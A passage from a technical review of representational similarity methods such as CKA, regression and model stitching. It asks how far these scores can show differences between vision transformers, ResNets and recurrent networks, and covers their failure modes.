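Raghu and colleagues tested whether the network preserves location through to its last layers by computing CKA between a single token in the last block and each patch of the input. Tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patch. Tokens at the edge also resembled other edge patches. A position in the ResNet's last layer was about equally similar to a wide area of the image.

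But the two kinds of network also differ in how they produce an answer. A ResNet averages over all positions, so training pushes every position to hold information about the whole image. A transformer with a class token reads its answer from that token, so its patch tokens need not hold such information. The group therefore trained a transformer that averages its patch tokens, as a ResNet does, and found that its tokens were much less tied to their locations.

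Linear probes on single tokens supported the same conclusion. Each probe learned to classify ImageNet images from ten examples per class. Probes on higher-layer tokens performed well in the ResNet and in the transformer with averaging, but badly in the transformer with a class token. How well the top layers preserve location therefore seems to depend largely on whether the classifier uses a class token or averaged tokens, and less on whether the network uses attention or convolution.

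The class token could also explain why the top layers of transformers and ResNets differ. Raghu and colleagues suggest that the last third of a transformer mainly processes this token, which has no counterpart in a ResNet. A natural test would be to compare the top layers of a ResNet with those of a transformer that averages its tokens instead. If they were similar, the difference would be due to the class token.

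Later comparisons often address this by processing both architectures' outputs in the same way. *Measuring the Measures* (2025), for example, uses the averaged features of convolutional networks and the average of transformers' patch tokens, excluding the class token. This makes the matrices more comparable, but it can't remove the class token's effect on the patch tokens during training.

Vision transformers also don't preserve location equally well for every token in an image. Darcet and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict each token's position. It was right for 41.7% of ordinary tokens and 22.8% of high-norm tokens.

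### Other architectures, optimizers and training objectives

*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced ConvNeXt, points out that convolutional networks and transformers differ in training procedure and in many design details, as well as in attention. The paper changed a standard ResNet step by step to resemble a transformer, without adding attention, and the result competed well with transformers in accuracy. Raghu and colleagues trained both kinds of network on JFT-300M, which rules out the training data as an explanation for their main maps, but not these other differences.

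Their appendix includes MLP-Mixer, which uses neither attention nor ordinary convolutions. It cuts the image into patches and mixes information between them with small MLPs. Its CKA maps had a small group of similar layers at the beginning, followed by a large group, and overall its representations were closer to a transformer's than to a ResNet's. Attention is therefore not necessary for this kind of map. MLP-Mixer shares several other features with transformers, including patches, skip connections, a constant resolution and early access to the whole image, and any of them could be responsible.

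*Norm or Direction?* (2026) uses CKA to compare VMamba, which passes information across the whole image with a state-space model (a kind of recurrent network), with MambaOut, which drops the state-space model and relies on convolutions. The early stages of the two networks were similar. MambaOut then kept similar representations through all its layers, while VMamba's final stage resembled neither MambaOut nor its own earlier blocks. Since the convolutional network had the uniform similarity map, uniformity is evidently not a reliable sign of whether a network mixes information globally or relies on convolutions.

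Transformers may be better distinguished by how smoothly their representations change across layers. In the study by Mahaut and Baroni, a ViT and DINOv2 changed gradually from layer to layer, and layers further apart were generally less alike. In the ConvNeXt trained with labels, the differences fluctuated. Measured from a middle layer, the information imbalance was about 0.2 at layer 5, 0.3 at layer 6 and below 0.2 at layer 7. The standard deviation of such changes was at least 0.1, compared with less than 0.05 in the other models. The accuracy of linear probes for single classes also rose and fell between neighboring layers in ConvNeXt, so the irregularity isn't specific to the index.

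Mahaut and Baroni suspect it comes from convolution, which can only combine nearby features. Results in their appendix suggest that training matters too. Two ConvNeXt models trained without labels changed much more smoothly, though still less smoothly than the transformers. One of them also has an extra normalization step, and the other learned from far more data, so the training objective may not be the only reason.

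Training can also produce large differences between networks with the same architecture. Walmer and colleagues computed CKA between the last layers of their six ViT-B/16 models, separately for class tokens and patch tokens. The supervised model and CLIP had fairly similar class tokens but dissimilar patch tokens. MAE's class token was about as similar to those of DINO and MoCo-v3 as to BEiT's, even though MAE and BEiT both learn by reconstruction. A low score between a transformer and a ResNet therefore can't be attributed to architecture unless the two had the same training objective, and the score may depend on which tokens the researchers compare.

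The optimizer, the rule for changing the weights in response to errors, also has an effect. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, trained a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16 for up to 4,000 passes through the data, continuing long after the networks could classify every training image correctly. They used CKA to compare each layer with itself at different times. The main changes happened at the same time across the transformer's layers but not across the ResNet's.

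They attribute this synchrony to the transformer's skip connections. If they are right, the result is not independent of the uniform maps, because skip connections copy any change in a lower layer to all the layers above it. The difference between the architectures also varied with the optimizer. With Adam, the first layer of the ResNet ended up more similar to its random starting state than to its state when the network performed best on new images. This didn't happen in the ResNet with plain stochastic gradient descent, or in the transformer.

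Individual features may develop on a different schedule from whole representations. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to follow features of the class token through training. Features in deeper layers settled earlier and more firmly than those in shallow layers. Early in training, the layer where a feature was easiest to detect changed for many features, shifting toward the input more often than away from it. Järve and colleagues note that CKA can't reveal these shifts, because two layers can have similar representations overall and still contain different features.

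## Whether similarity scores can identify an architecture

Architecture is only one possible reason for a low CKA score between a transformer and a ResNet. Researchers can test whether an index detects architecture by treating a network of known architecture as unknown and checking whether the index matches it to the right architecture.

### Recovering a known network

Neuroscientists often rank artificial networks by how well they predict brain recordings, but very different architectures get almost the same scores. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) took up this test in *System Identification of Neural Systems* for that reason. In three of the four macaque visual areas they examined, the scores' standard deviation across networks was 0.023 or less. Either the architectures are equally good models of the brain, or the method can't tell them apart.

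To find out which, they replaced the brain with an artificial network, the target. The six candidates were three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), the transformer ViT-B/32, MLP-Mixer, and CORnet-S, whose recurrent connections feed activity back into the same layer. One candidate had the target's architecture and training data but a different seed, except when the target was MLP-Mixer, in which case that candidate had the target's own weights. They showed every network 3,200 images of synthetic objects and sampled 3,000 neurons from each target layer. They scored the candidates with linear CKA and with linear regression, which predicts each target neuron from a candidate's layer and measures the correlation on held-out images.

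CKA ranked the true architecture first for every target. Regression identified the true architecture for most layers but failed on several in VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. In some cases it matched ResNet18 to CORnet-S, which would lead a researcher to infer recurrent connections in a network that has none.

Under CKA, some wrong candidates scored nearly as high as the correct one, even when the correct one was an MLP-Mixer with the same weights as the target. Two identical networks have a CKA of exactly 1 if the comparison includes all their neurons, so sampling must have lowered the MLP-Mixer's score. When Han's group included every target neuron, which is the relevant case for comparing artificial networks, the true architecture scored clearly higher than the others. But the test was easy in other ways, because the data had no noise and the right answer was always among the candidates.

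Noise makes the task harder, at least for flexible methods. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) used linear maps to fit the representations of 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures is the odd one out. They then used each fitted model to simulate answers as variable as people's, and refitted all 20 models to those answers. Even with millions of simulated answers, the model that had produced them ranked first less than 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The errors were systematic, and much of the problem was that the linear map changed the geometry that distinguishes one model from another. CKA involves no such fitting, so the 80% figure doesn't apply to it.

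### How the images affect identification

Han's group also asked which images are best for telling architectures apart. They used an identifiability index, which compares the score of the matching candidate, $s_{\text{match}}$, with the average score of the others:

$$\frac{s_{\text{match}}-\bar s_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{match}}+\bar s_{\text{other}}}$$

Synthetic objects, ImageNet photographs and pictures from the web all gave higher values than images of texture and noise. The web pictures gave values at least as high as those from the ImageNet photographs, even though the targets had been trained on ImageNet. Identification also improved with depth.

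The texture and noise set, however, had just 135 images, while the others had at least 3,000. Suppose the layers have an effective dimensionality of 50, and that with unlimited images the matching candidate would have a CKA of 0.8 and the others 0.5. With the ordinary estimator, whose formula the paper gives, the identifiability index would be 0.225 on 3,000 images and 0.147 on 135, regardless of what the images show. Regression also has much less data to fit with only 135 images. The number of images may therefore explain part of the result.

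### Convolution against attention

Most published claims are about families, such as convolutional networks and transformers, rather than about one exact design. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three targets, leaving out the target's own architecture. The table counts the target layers where the average scores of the two families did not differ significantly:

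| Target | CKA | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 7 | 1 |

Even where the averages differed, the scores of individual networks usually overlapped. A researcher who compared the target with one convolutional network and one transformer could have reached either conclusion, depending on which two networks they chose. CKA also lost its advantage here and, according to Avitan and Golan, was somewhat more likely than regression to pick the wrong family when the true architecture was missing from the candidates.

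The transformer family included several versions of Swin, which borrows design features from convolutional networks, so the families were not cleanly separated. The convolutional family included VGG11, VGG16 and a variant of VGG13, so the good result for VGG13 may reflect its similarity to these models more than to convolutional networks in general.

*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* reports much better separation. Wu and colleagues took 35 vision models, all trained on the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet, and sorted them into six families by architecture and by whether training used labels. For each index they computed d′, the gap between the average score within families and the average score between them, divided by the typical spread of the scores:

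| Index | d′ |
|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis (correlates tables of distances) | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching (pairs individual neurons) | 3.59 |
| Procrustes similarity | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

The indices that ignore stretching did worst, which suggests that architectures and training methods differ more in how much variance lies along each direction than in which directions are present. But these d′ values are averages over separate comparisons, each between two families. *Measuring the Measures*, an earlier version of the study, also pooled all the pairs. Under the best index, a random pair from the same family then scored higher than a random pair from different families 93% of the time, so no single cutoff score separates all same-family pairs from all different-family pairs.

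The earlier paper also concedes that the test rests on the intuition that families should form clusters. But if two architectures learn the same representation, a good index should not separate them.

The two groups' results are compatible. Wu's group compared narrow families (all the convolutional networks trained without labels were versions of ResNet-50) using only the layer before the output, while Han's group compared broad families across many layers. CKA can identify closely related networks trained in the same way, but it is much less reliable at detecting a general property such as convolution.

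### Recurrent networks that solve a task alike

Two architectures may solve a task in the same way even when an index separates them. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a sequence step by step and update an internal state each time. They combined four architectures, two activation functions (the nonlinear function that each neuron applies), three sizes and four strengths of regularization. With 30 seeds for each combination, this made 2,880 networks per task.

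Each network learned to remember the latest value on each of three inputs, to produce a sine wave of a requested frequency, or to add up one of two noisy inputs while ignoring the other. On all three tasks, both SVCCA and CKA grouped the networks by architecture.

The team then looked for each network's fixed points, the states it stays in while its input is constant. In the memory task, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered values, with unstable ones between them. The team drew the fixed points as a graph, linking two wherever a small push could carry the network from one to the other. The graphs were very similar across architectures. In the sine-wave task, every architecture had one fixed point per frequency, and the network's state oscillated around it at about the right speed.

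The agreement was incomplete. In the adding task, the arrangement of fixed points depended on the activation function, and the more complex architectures spread the running total over many more dimensions than the simplest one. For the memory task, the team removed some of the variation by discarding networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which made up less than 10% of the total.

On the adding task, trained networks with the ReLU activation function (which sets negative values to zero) were more similar under SVCCA to untrained ReLU networks than to trained networks with tanh (a smooth function that ranges from −1 to 1). Much of what SVCCA measured was therefore present before training.

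### How geometry can differ when the computation does not

Suppose that a network's state follows the rule $h_t=F(h_{t-1},x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$. Now describe every state $h$ by new coordinates $g=\Phi(h)$, where $\Phi$ is any smooth function with a smooth inverse. The new states follow the rule

$$g_t=\Phi\big(F(\Phi^{-1}(g_{t-1}),\,x_t)\big)$$

Each fixed point of the first system corresponds to a fixed point of the second, with the same stability and the same routes between them. If the readouts also match, the two systems produce identical outputs. But $\Phi$ can stretch or bend the space, which changes the distances between states. Stretching affects CKA scores, and bending affects CCA scores.

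In the memory task, suppose two networks both store the three remembered values along three directions of equal variance. Each also has a fourth direction of the same variance, which indicates whether the first two values agree in network A and whether the last two agree in network B. Neither network's output uses its fourth direction. Across the eight memories, the two extra signals are uncorrelated with each other and with the stored values, so the networks share three of four directions. CKA, Procrustes similarity, SVCCA and mean squared CCA are all 0.75, even though both networks store the same eight memories and read them out in the same way.

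Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, show that CKA can fall arbitrarily close to 0 while part of a network still carries out the original solution, if the rest of the network's activity adds enough irrelevant dimensions.

A difference in geometry can also reflect a real difference in computation. In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) trained 100 RNNs for each of six architectures, which combined three activation functions with two connectivity rules, and analyzed the best 50. On a task where the network must choose according to one of two stimuli and ignore the other, tanh networks differed from ReLU and sigmoid networks in both their activity patterns and their fixed points.

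To compare the mechanisms, they fitted a small circuit to each of the ten best networks of every architecture. In ReLU and sigmoid networks, the context signal suppressed the neurons that carried the irrelevant stimulus. In tanh networks, it pushed those neurons to the top of their range, where further input had no effect. The circuits led to different predictions about stimuli stronger than any in training, and simulations confirmed these predictions.

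In random, untrained networks, the activity patterns already differed between architectures but the fixed points hardly did, so training produced the differences in fixed points. Tolmachev and Engel compared the positions of the fixed points, which is a stricter test than comparing graphs. Still, both studies found that the activation function affected the fixed points in a task of this kind. The claim that all architectures share the same dynamics seems too strong, though it holds fairly well for the memory and sine-wave tasks.

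Trained networks can also agree when a task has more than one solution. Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 RNNs with different seeds and scales of starting weights to add up one of two inputs, and all found the usual solution, in which the total moves along a line of fixed points. Networks penalized for resembling an earlier one learned the task with oscillating activity instead.

For recurrent networks, researchers can compare the dynamics directly. Dynamical Similarity Analysis, as *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) describes it, fits a matrix $A$ to each network that predicts its activity one step ahead. The distance between networks $X$ and $Y$ is what remains after the best rotation $C$:

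$$d=\min_{C^{\top}C=I}\|A_X-CA_YC^{-1}\|_F$$

A network that classifies a single image in one pass has no dynamics over time, so comparisons of vision models need other evidence of how the models compute.

### Architecture compared with training objective

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues asked whether a comparison of models on one set of images holds on another. They correlated the CKA scores for all pairs of their vision models on one dataset with the scores for the same pairs on another. The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so on average one dataset's scores account for about 57% of the variance in another's. Models that are more alike on one dataset tend to be more alike on another, but there are many exceptions, especially with medical images and photographs of aircraft.

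The correlations were highest among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and lowest between models trained with class labels and models trained on captioned images. Convolutional networks and transformers did not differ significantly in consistency, though pairs that mixed the two were slightly less consistent.

Two groups of models could differ in the same way on every dataset, so consistency across datasets doesn't show that models are similar. The evidence about similarity comes from plots that place similar models close together. On the three datasets shown, models mostly grouped by training objective, with no obvious grouping by architecture. Wu's group similarly found, after combining several indices, that ResNets trained without labels were closer to transformers trained without labels than to ResNets trained with labels.

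But in Ciernik's collection, the objective was confounded with the training data. Every model trained on the largest datasets had learned from captions, and no caption-trained model had used ImageNet. The team repeated the analysis with six reference models, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-L for each of three objectives, and found the same pattern for both architectures. This controls for architecture and size but not for training data. In a separate test, four convolutional architectures gave more consistent similarities when trained on photographs of places than when trained on ImageNet, so the subject matter of the training images has its own effect.

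These comparisons mostly used layers at or near the end of the network, where the training objective acts most directly. They don't rule out large differences between architectures in the lower layers, where the evidence from attention distances is strongest.

The objective may not always dominate either. *MOSAIC* (Chanda and Madiraju, 2026) cites a study of six models for pathology slides that found no consistent evidence that models with the same type of pretraining are more alike. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) examined how widely the individual dimensions of a model's representation recur in other models. It varied the objective and the training data separately, for example by comparing seven transformers that shared a design and objective but were trained on different web datasets, and concluded that no single factor explains which dimensions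 are universal.

### What a claim about architecture needs

Chanda and Madiraju measure the effect of architecture as the average similarity of models that share an architecture, minus the average similarity of those that don't:

$$\Delta_{\text{arch}}=\mathbb{E}[S_{ij}\mid a_i=a_j]-\mathbb{E}[S_{ij}\mid a_i\neq a_j]$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the score for models $i$ and $j$, and $a_i$ is the architecture of model $i$. The effect of the objective is defined in the same way. If every convolutional network in a collection learned from labels and every transformer learned without them, the two effects are the same number and cannot be separated. Comparing only models with the same objective and training data avoids this problem.

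A paper also has to report the similarity within each architecture separately. Suppose that, across different seeds, the average CKA is 0.9 between transformers, 0.6 between ResNets, and 0.7 between a transformer and a ResNet. The average within architectures is 0.75, so $\Delta_{\text{arch}}$ is positive, yet ResNets are on average more similar to transformers than to other ResNets. To show that the architectures differ, a paper should report a mixed-pair score that is lower than both within-architecture scores.

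Attributing a difference in similarity scores to architecture takes several seeds of each network. One test shuffles the architecture labels among the networks and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. With three networks of each kind, there are only 10 ways to split them into two equal groups, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1. With four of each, there are 35 splits and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.03. With five, there are 126 splits and it is about 0.008. If the networks are all seeds of one ResNet and one transformer, the conclusion applies only to those two designs. For a claim about convolution or attention in general, the test should include different designs from each family. The 2021 comparison of vision transformers with ResNets had only six networks.

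Finally, the result should hold on more than one set of images. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) compares model families on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, on the grounds that CKA is relatively insensitive to the choice of inputs. Ciernik's results contradict this assumption. *The Triangle of Similarity* also treats vision-language models as a separate architectural family from convolutional networks and vision transformers, although the ones it tests process images with vision transformers. A difference between the vision-language models and the vision transformers could therefore come from their training alone.

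## Testing a similarity claim against what the networks do

Even in a carefully controlled comparison, a similarity score can be a poor guide to how networks behave. Researchers have changed networks' similarity scores with almost no change in their accuracy. They have also developed tests that directly measure whether one network can use another's representation.

### Moving a few points

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, which appeared at a conference in 2023, calculated how linear CKA responds when some of the points in a representation move. Each point is the vector of activations for one input. Start with a centered representation $X$ and make a copy. In the copy, leave a subset $S$ of the points in place and shift all the others by a distance $c$ in the same direction. As $c$ grows, CKA between the original and the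 copy approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of points that stay in place, $\bar x_S$ is their average position, $\overline{\|x\|^2}$ is the average squared length of all the points, and $D$ is the effective dimensionality of $X$. The formula doesn't depend on the direction of the shift. When $c$ is very large, nearly all the variance in the copy lies along that direction and separates only the points that moved from those that didn't. CKA then measures how strongly the original representation separated the same two groups.

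Because of the centering, moving one point away from the rest is equivalent to moving the rest away from it, so the formula also covers a single outlier. Take 10,000 points with an effective dimensionality of 100, and move one point whose squared length is average. The limit is

$$\frac{1}{9{,}999}\times1\times\sqrt{100}\approx0.001$$

CKA falls almost to zero, although the other 9,999 points have kept their positions relative to one another.

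The point has to move a long way to lower CKA substantially. If the variance in this example is spread evenly over 100 dimensions, moving the point ten times the typical length leaves CKA at about 0.99, while moving it a hundred times that length lowers CKA to about 0.10. Davari's group also had to move a single point a long way to get this effect in real activations from a convolutional network.

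When a large group of points moves, a much smaller shift is enough to lower CKA. In an artificial test, the team drew 10,000 points from each of two neighboring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and shifted one cube. CKA quickly fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of 0.11. A version of CKA based on distances also fell, unless the team tuned it to respond only to very close neighbors.

A shift can also leave a classifier's decisions unchanged. Suppose a linear classifier separates two groups by $w\cdot x$. If the shift $v$ is perpendicular to $w$, then $w\cdot(x+cv)=w\cdot x$, and every point stays on the same side of the boundary and at the same distance from it. Davari and colleagues shifted one class of CIFAR-10 images in this way in a network's last hidden layer. CKA dropped to nearly zero, but a single linear classifier could still classify more than 90% of the images correctly in both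 the original and shifted versions. The shift would leave a later layer in a real network unaffected only if that layer's weights were also perpendicular to the shift.

### High scores between different networks

The team also looked for high similarity scores between networks that ought to differ. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and another on the same images with random labels, which it could only memorize, and left a third untrained. In the early layers, CKA between the normally trained network and each of the other two was high. But the filters in the first two layers looked very different, and linear probes showed that the features were not equally useful for classifying the images.

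The filters are weak evidence against CKA, because two sets of filters can look different and still arrange the images in the same way. The probes are better evidence, and they fit the finding by Cui's group that much of early layers' similarity comes from the pixels.

### Rewriting a CKA map

The most striking experiments changed whole CKA maps. Davari and colleagues took a trained network and continued training it with two goals, to reproduce its original outputs and to match a target map:

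$$L=L_{\text{outputs}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\ln\cosh\left(M_{ij}-M_{ij}^{\text{target}}\right)$$

$M_{ij}$ is the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$. The second term is zero when the map matches the target and grows with each difference between them. The procedure reduced $\lambda$ to give the outputs more weight whenever accuracy on held-out images fell by more than a set tolerance, and increased $\lambda$ otherwise.

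| Network trained on CIFAR-10 | Target map | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | first and last layers similar | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| Small convolutional network | all layers similar | 85.9% | 85.5% |
| Small convolutional network | all layers dissimilar | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| Small convolutional network | five drawings, including a goblin and a carrot | 85.9% | 85.3%–85.7% |
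| ResNet-34, 2× width | map of the standard-width network | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-34, 4× width | map of the standard-width network | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-34, 5× width | map of the standard-width network | 93.7% | 93.2% |
| Vision transformer | all blocks similar | 88.7% | 88.5% |
| Vision transformer | all blocks dissimilar | 88.7% | 85.2% |

The patterns typical of wide ResNets disappeared from their similarity maps. The new maps also persisted on microscope slides of tissue, although the networks had seen only CIFAR-10 during the procedure. The team used the debiased estimator, so a shortage of images can't explain these results.

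Networks with equal accuracy could still behave differently on unusual images. The team therefore tested the small network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, such as blurred or noisy ones. The original network averaged 66.0% accuracy, and the three versions with uniformly changed or first-to-last similarity averaged between 65.5% and 66.0%.

The procedure did not specify how the representations should change. In the network whose layers had all become similar, it moved a group of images from one class far away from the rest, much as in the theorem.

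A CKA map doesn't determine what a network does. In one experiment, a convolutional network ten times wider than a narrow one took on a map almost identical to the narrow network's, yet it still classified 92.0% of the images correctly, compared with 85.9% for the narrow one. Networks with almost the same function can also have very different maps.

### How far this applies to ordinary training

Ordinary training has no term that rewards a particular CKA map, so the existence of a network with a misleading map doesn't show that training would normally find one. Davari's group write that "it is not our intention to cast doubts over linear CKA" or over recent work that used it, and that the changes they studied may never arise in many applications. They urge caution mainly where the training procedure is unknown or inconsistent, as with many downloaded models.

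Some maps were harder to produce than others. Making all the blocks of a vision transformer dissimilar lowered its accuracy by 3.5 points, perhaps because skip connections tend to keep the blocks alike.

But ordinary training produces the kind of outlier that the theorem describes, even when nobody is optimizing for a misleading score. Examples include the dominant datapoints in large ResNets and the massive activations in language models.

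*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) repeated the outlier test with other indices, disturbing 2% of the points in a representation. As the disturbance grew, CKA and an index that counts shared nearest neighbors both fell to nearly zero on artificial and real data, so switching to a neighbor-based index won't necessarily solve the problem. Indices that use only the order of similarities remained stable, because the share of outliers limits how much they can change.

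Copying a neuron can also lower CKA without removing any information. *Contravariance Theory* proves that duplication can drive the score to zero. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and a second layer is the same except that it has 100 copies of one of them. A later layer could get the same output from the second layer by dividing that neuron's weight among its copies. Yet CKA between the two layers is 0.20, and with more copies it approaches 0.10.

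In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out exactly how much freedom training leaves in networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions. The output weights in these networks can undo any invertible linear map of the hidden activations, which is the argument for using CCA. Braun and colleagues used this kind of freedom to arrange the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant without affecting the task. But among the solutions with the smallest weights, the hidden layers were identical up to a rotation or reflection, so any two of them would have a CKA of 1.

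Braun and colleagues also found that networks robust to noise in their weights must use representations specific to the task. Neither robustness to input noise nor low error on new data requires such representations. Their simulations of nonlinear networks gave consistent results. Many training procedures penalize large weights, which may be one reason ordinary networks resemble each other more than their outputs require. If so, a CKA map can still be informative about networks from the same ordinary training procedure, once the analyst has ruled out outliers.

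### How model stitching works

Model stitching tests directly whether one network can use another's representation. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it as an alternative to similarity indices:

1. Train networks A and B, then freeze their weights.
2. Choose a layer $\ell$. Keep the layers of B up to that point and the layers of A above it.
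3. Connect the two parts with a small trainable layer $s$, the stitch. In a convolutional network, this is a 1 × 1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position but can't move information between positions. In a vision transformer, it is a linear map that treats every token in the same way.
4. Train only the stitch, on the original task.
5. Measure the error of the combined network on test images and subtract the error of A.

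The result is the stitching penalty:

$$\text{penalty}=\min_s L\big(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ B_{\le\ell}\big)-L(A)$$

A penalty of 3 points means the combined network makes three more errors per hundred images than A does. This is easier to interpret than the difference between CKA scores of 0.8 and 0.9. A negative penalty means A performs better with B's lower layers than with its own.

The stitch has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. As a control, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network to a trained one. The penalty was high in the later layers but low in the early ones. CKA showed the same pattern, so the early layers were similar by both methods even though one network was untrained. Enlarging the stitch's filters from 1 × 1 to as much as 9 × 9 hardly changed the results for networks trained from different seeds.

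Stitching also has an advantage over linear probes in early layers. A linear probe classifies poorly from an early representation, even a good one, because the classes are not yet linearly separable. A stitched network instead passes the representation through A's remaining layers.

### Where stitching and CKA disagree

Bansal's group stitched pairs of networks that differed only in their seed, using ResNets of several widths, a 164-layer ResNet, a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. The stitched networks worked almost as well as the originals at every layer, with error at most about 3 points higher. The result was similar when the two networks had trained on separate sets of images.

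They then compared training objectives. On ImageNet, they took ResNet-50 networks that had learned without labels by three methods, SimCLR, SwAV and DINO, and stitched them to one that had learned from labels. The penalty was at most about 5 points. The clearest disagreements with CKA came from these and related experiments:

| Comparison | CKA | Stitching |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds | can be near 0 inside a block structure | penalty up to 3 points |
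| SimCLR and training with labels, CIFAR-10 | 0.35–0.9, depending on the layer | penalty up to 3 points |
| ResNet-18 at 0.25× and 2× width | 0.7–0.9 | wider layers improve narrower networks, but not vice versa |
| Training on 5,000 and 25,000 images | can be near 0 | layers trained on more images improve weaker networks |

The first CKA entry comes from Nguyen's study of very wide and deep ResNets, so it doesn't describe most of the pairs that Bansal's group stitched. The 164-layer ResNet is the most relevant, because Nguyen's group found block structure in networks of that depth. If Bansal's versions also had block structure, the successful stitching suggests that the later layers can do without the dominant component that differs between seeds, or that a simple linear map can correct for the difference.

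Stitching gives a separate result for each direction, so the width and data experiments can distinguish a better representation from one that is merely different. A low score on a symmetric index such as CKA can't, because the score is the same whichever network comes first. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, show why both directions are necessary. A network's lower layer always stitches to its own higher layers if the stitch can reproduce the steps in between, but the reverse usually fails because the higher layer has discarded information. They therefore divide the accuracy of each stitched network by the accuracy of the network that supplied its upper layers, and take the smaller of the two ratios.

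The training objective affects some layers more than others. Bansal's group trained networks only to distinguish animals from objects, or with some or all of the labels replaced at random, and stitched them to a network trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The lower half of their layers worked as well as that network's own, except when all the labels were random. Changing the labels had more effect on the upper layers.

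CKA and stitching can disagree because they are insensitive to different changes. If the positions in a convolutional layer are rearranged in the same way for every image, CKA between the original and rearranged representations, once flattened, is exactly 1. But a 1 × 1 stitch can't restore the order, so the layers above receive scrambled input. When two layers differ only in activity that the task doesn't need, CKA can be low even though stitching works, because the stitch can discard that activity.

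Bansal and colleagues illustrate the second case with a layer that has gained 1,000 random neurons, but these neurons may lower CKA less than the example suggests. If the original layer has 512 neurons and an effective dimensionality of 25, and each random neuron varies as much as the average original neuron, CKA between the original and enlarged layers is still 0.96. Low scores in practice therefore require either much stronger irrelevant activity or real differences in the large components.

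### Stitching networks that use different information

A successful stitch doesn't prove that two networks respond to the same features. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one ResNet-18 to recognize handwritten digits on randomly colored backgrounds, and another to recognize the background color while the digits varied. They then stitched the color network's lower layers to the digit network's upper layers, using images in which each digit always had its own color. At every layer, the stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

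The color network might have passed on some information about shape, so the team removed the digits. They trained a network on plain colored squares and stitched it to one trained on gray digits. They also used only colored squares to train and test the stitch. The digit network was 99.0% accurate on its own task. When stitched to the color network's lower layers, it classified 100% of the colored squares correctly.

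Even random numbers worked. Smith and colleagues created one random vector for each class, added noise to produce many examples, and fed these through a stitch into a trained network. They repeated this with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and also stitched an ImageNet network's lower layers to a network that recognizes bird songs from images of their sound spectra:

| Position of the stitch | Random clusters into the ImageNet network | Ten ImageNet classes into the birdsong network |
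|---|---|---|
| Before block 1 | 4.8% | 15.4% |
| Before block 2 | 4.1% | 19.0% |
| Before block 3 | 96.6% | 25.0% |
| Before block 4 | 100% | 46.2% |
| Before block 5 | 100% | 75.6% |
| Before the classifier | 100% | 88.4% |
| Upper network on its own task | 76.1% | 78.0% |

Smith's group think that stitching succeeds in these cases because the lower layers have already sorted the inputs into clusters. Linear algebra supports this. Suppose that the lower network produces $K$ tight clusters with centers $m_1,\dots,m_K$, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. For each class, choose an activation vector $t_k$ that the upper network assigns to that class. There is then a matrix $M$ with

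$$Mm_k=t_k\quad\text{for every }k$$

A linear stitch can therefore send each cluster to any class, whatever the clusters represent. Smith and colleagues confirmed this by stitching a network to itself with shifted labels, so that an image of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. The stitched network did this well, especially when the stitch was in a later layer.

The table also shows that the objection is weaker for middle layers. Images and bird songs became compatible only just before the classifier, where the ImageNet network had largely separated the classes. In the middle layers, the stitched network performed much worse than the birdsong network did on its own task. So a low penalty in the middle of a network is better evidence of similar processing than a low penalty near the output. The colored digits are an exception, probably because color is easy to separate from the first layer on.

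A failed stitch is ambiguous too, because a suitable linear map may not exist or training may not have found it. Smith's group trained their ImageNet stitches for only 20 passes and didn't tune the settings. They also found that stitching a network to itself could raise its accuracy, so the stitch does more than align two representations. Small negative penalties are therefore weak evidence that one representation is better than another. *Model Stitching*, an earlier study of small ResNets, gives another reason for caution because it reports unexpectedly high accuracy in some stitched networks.

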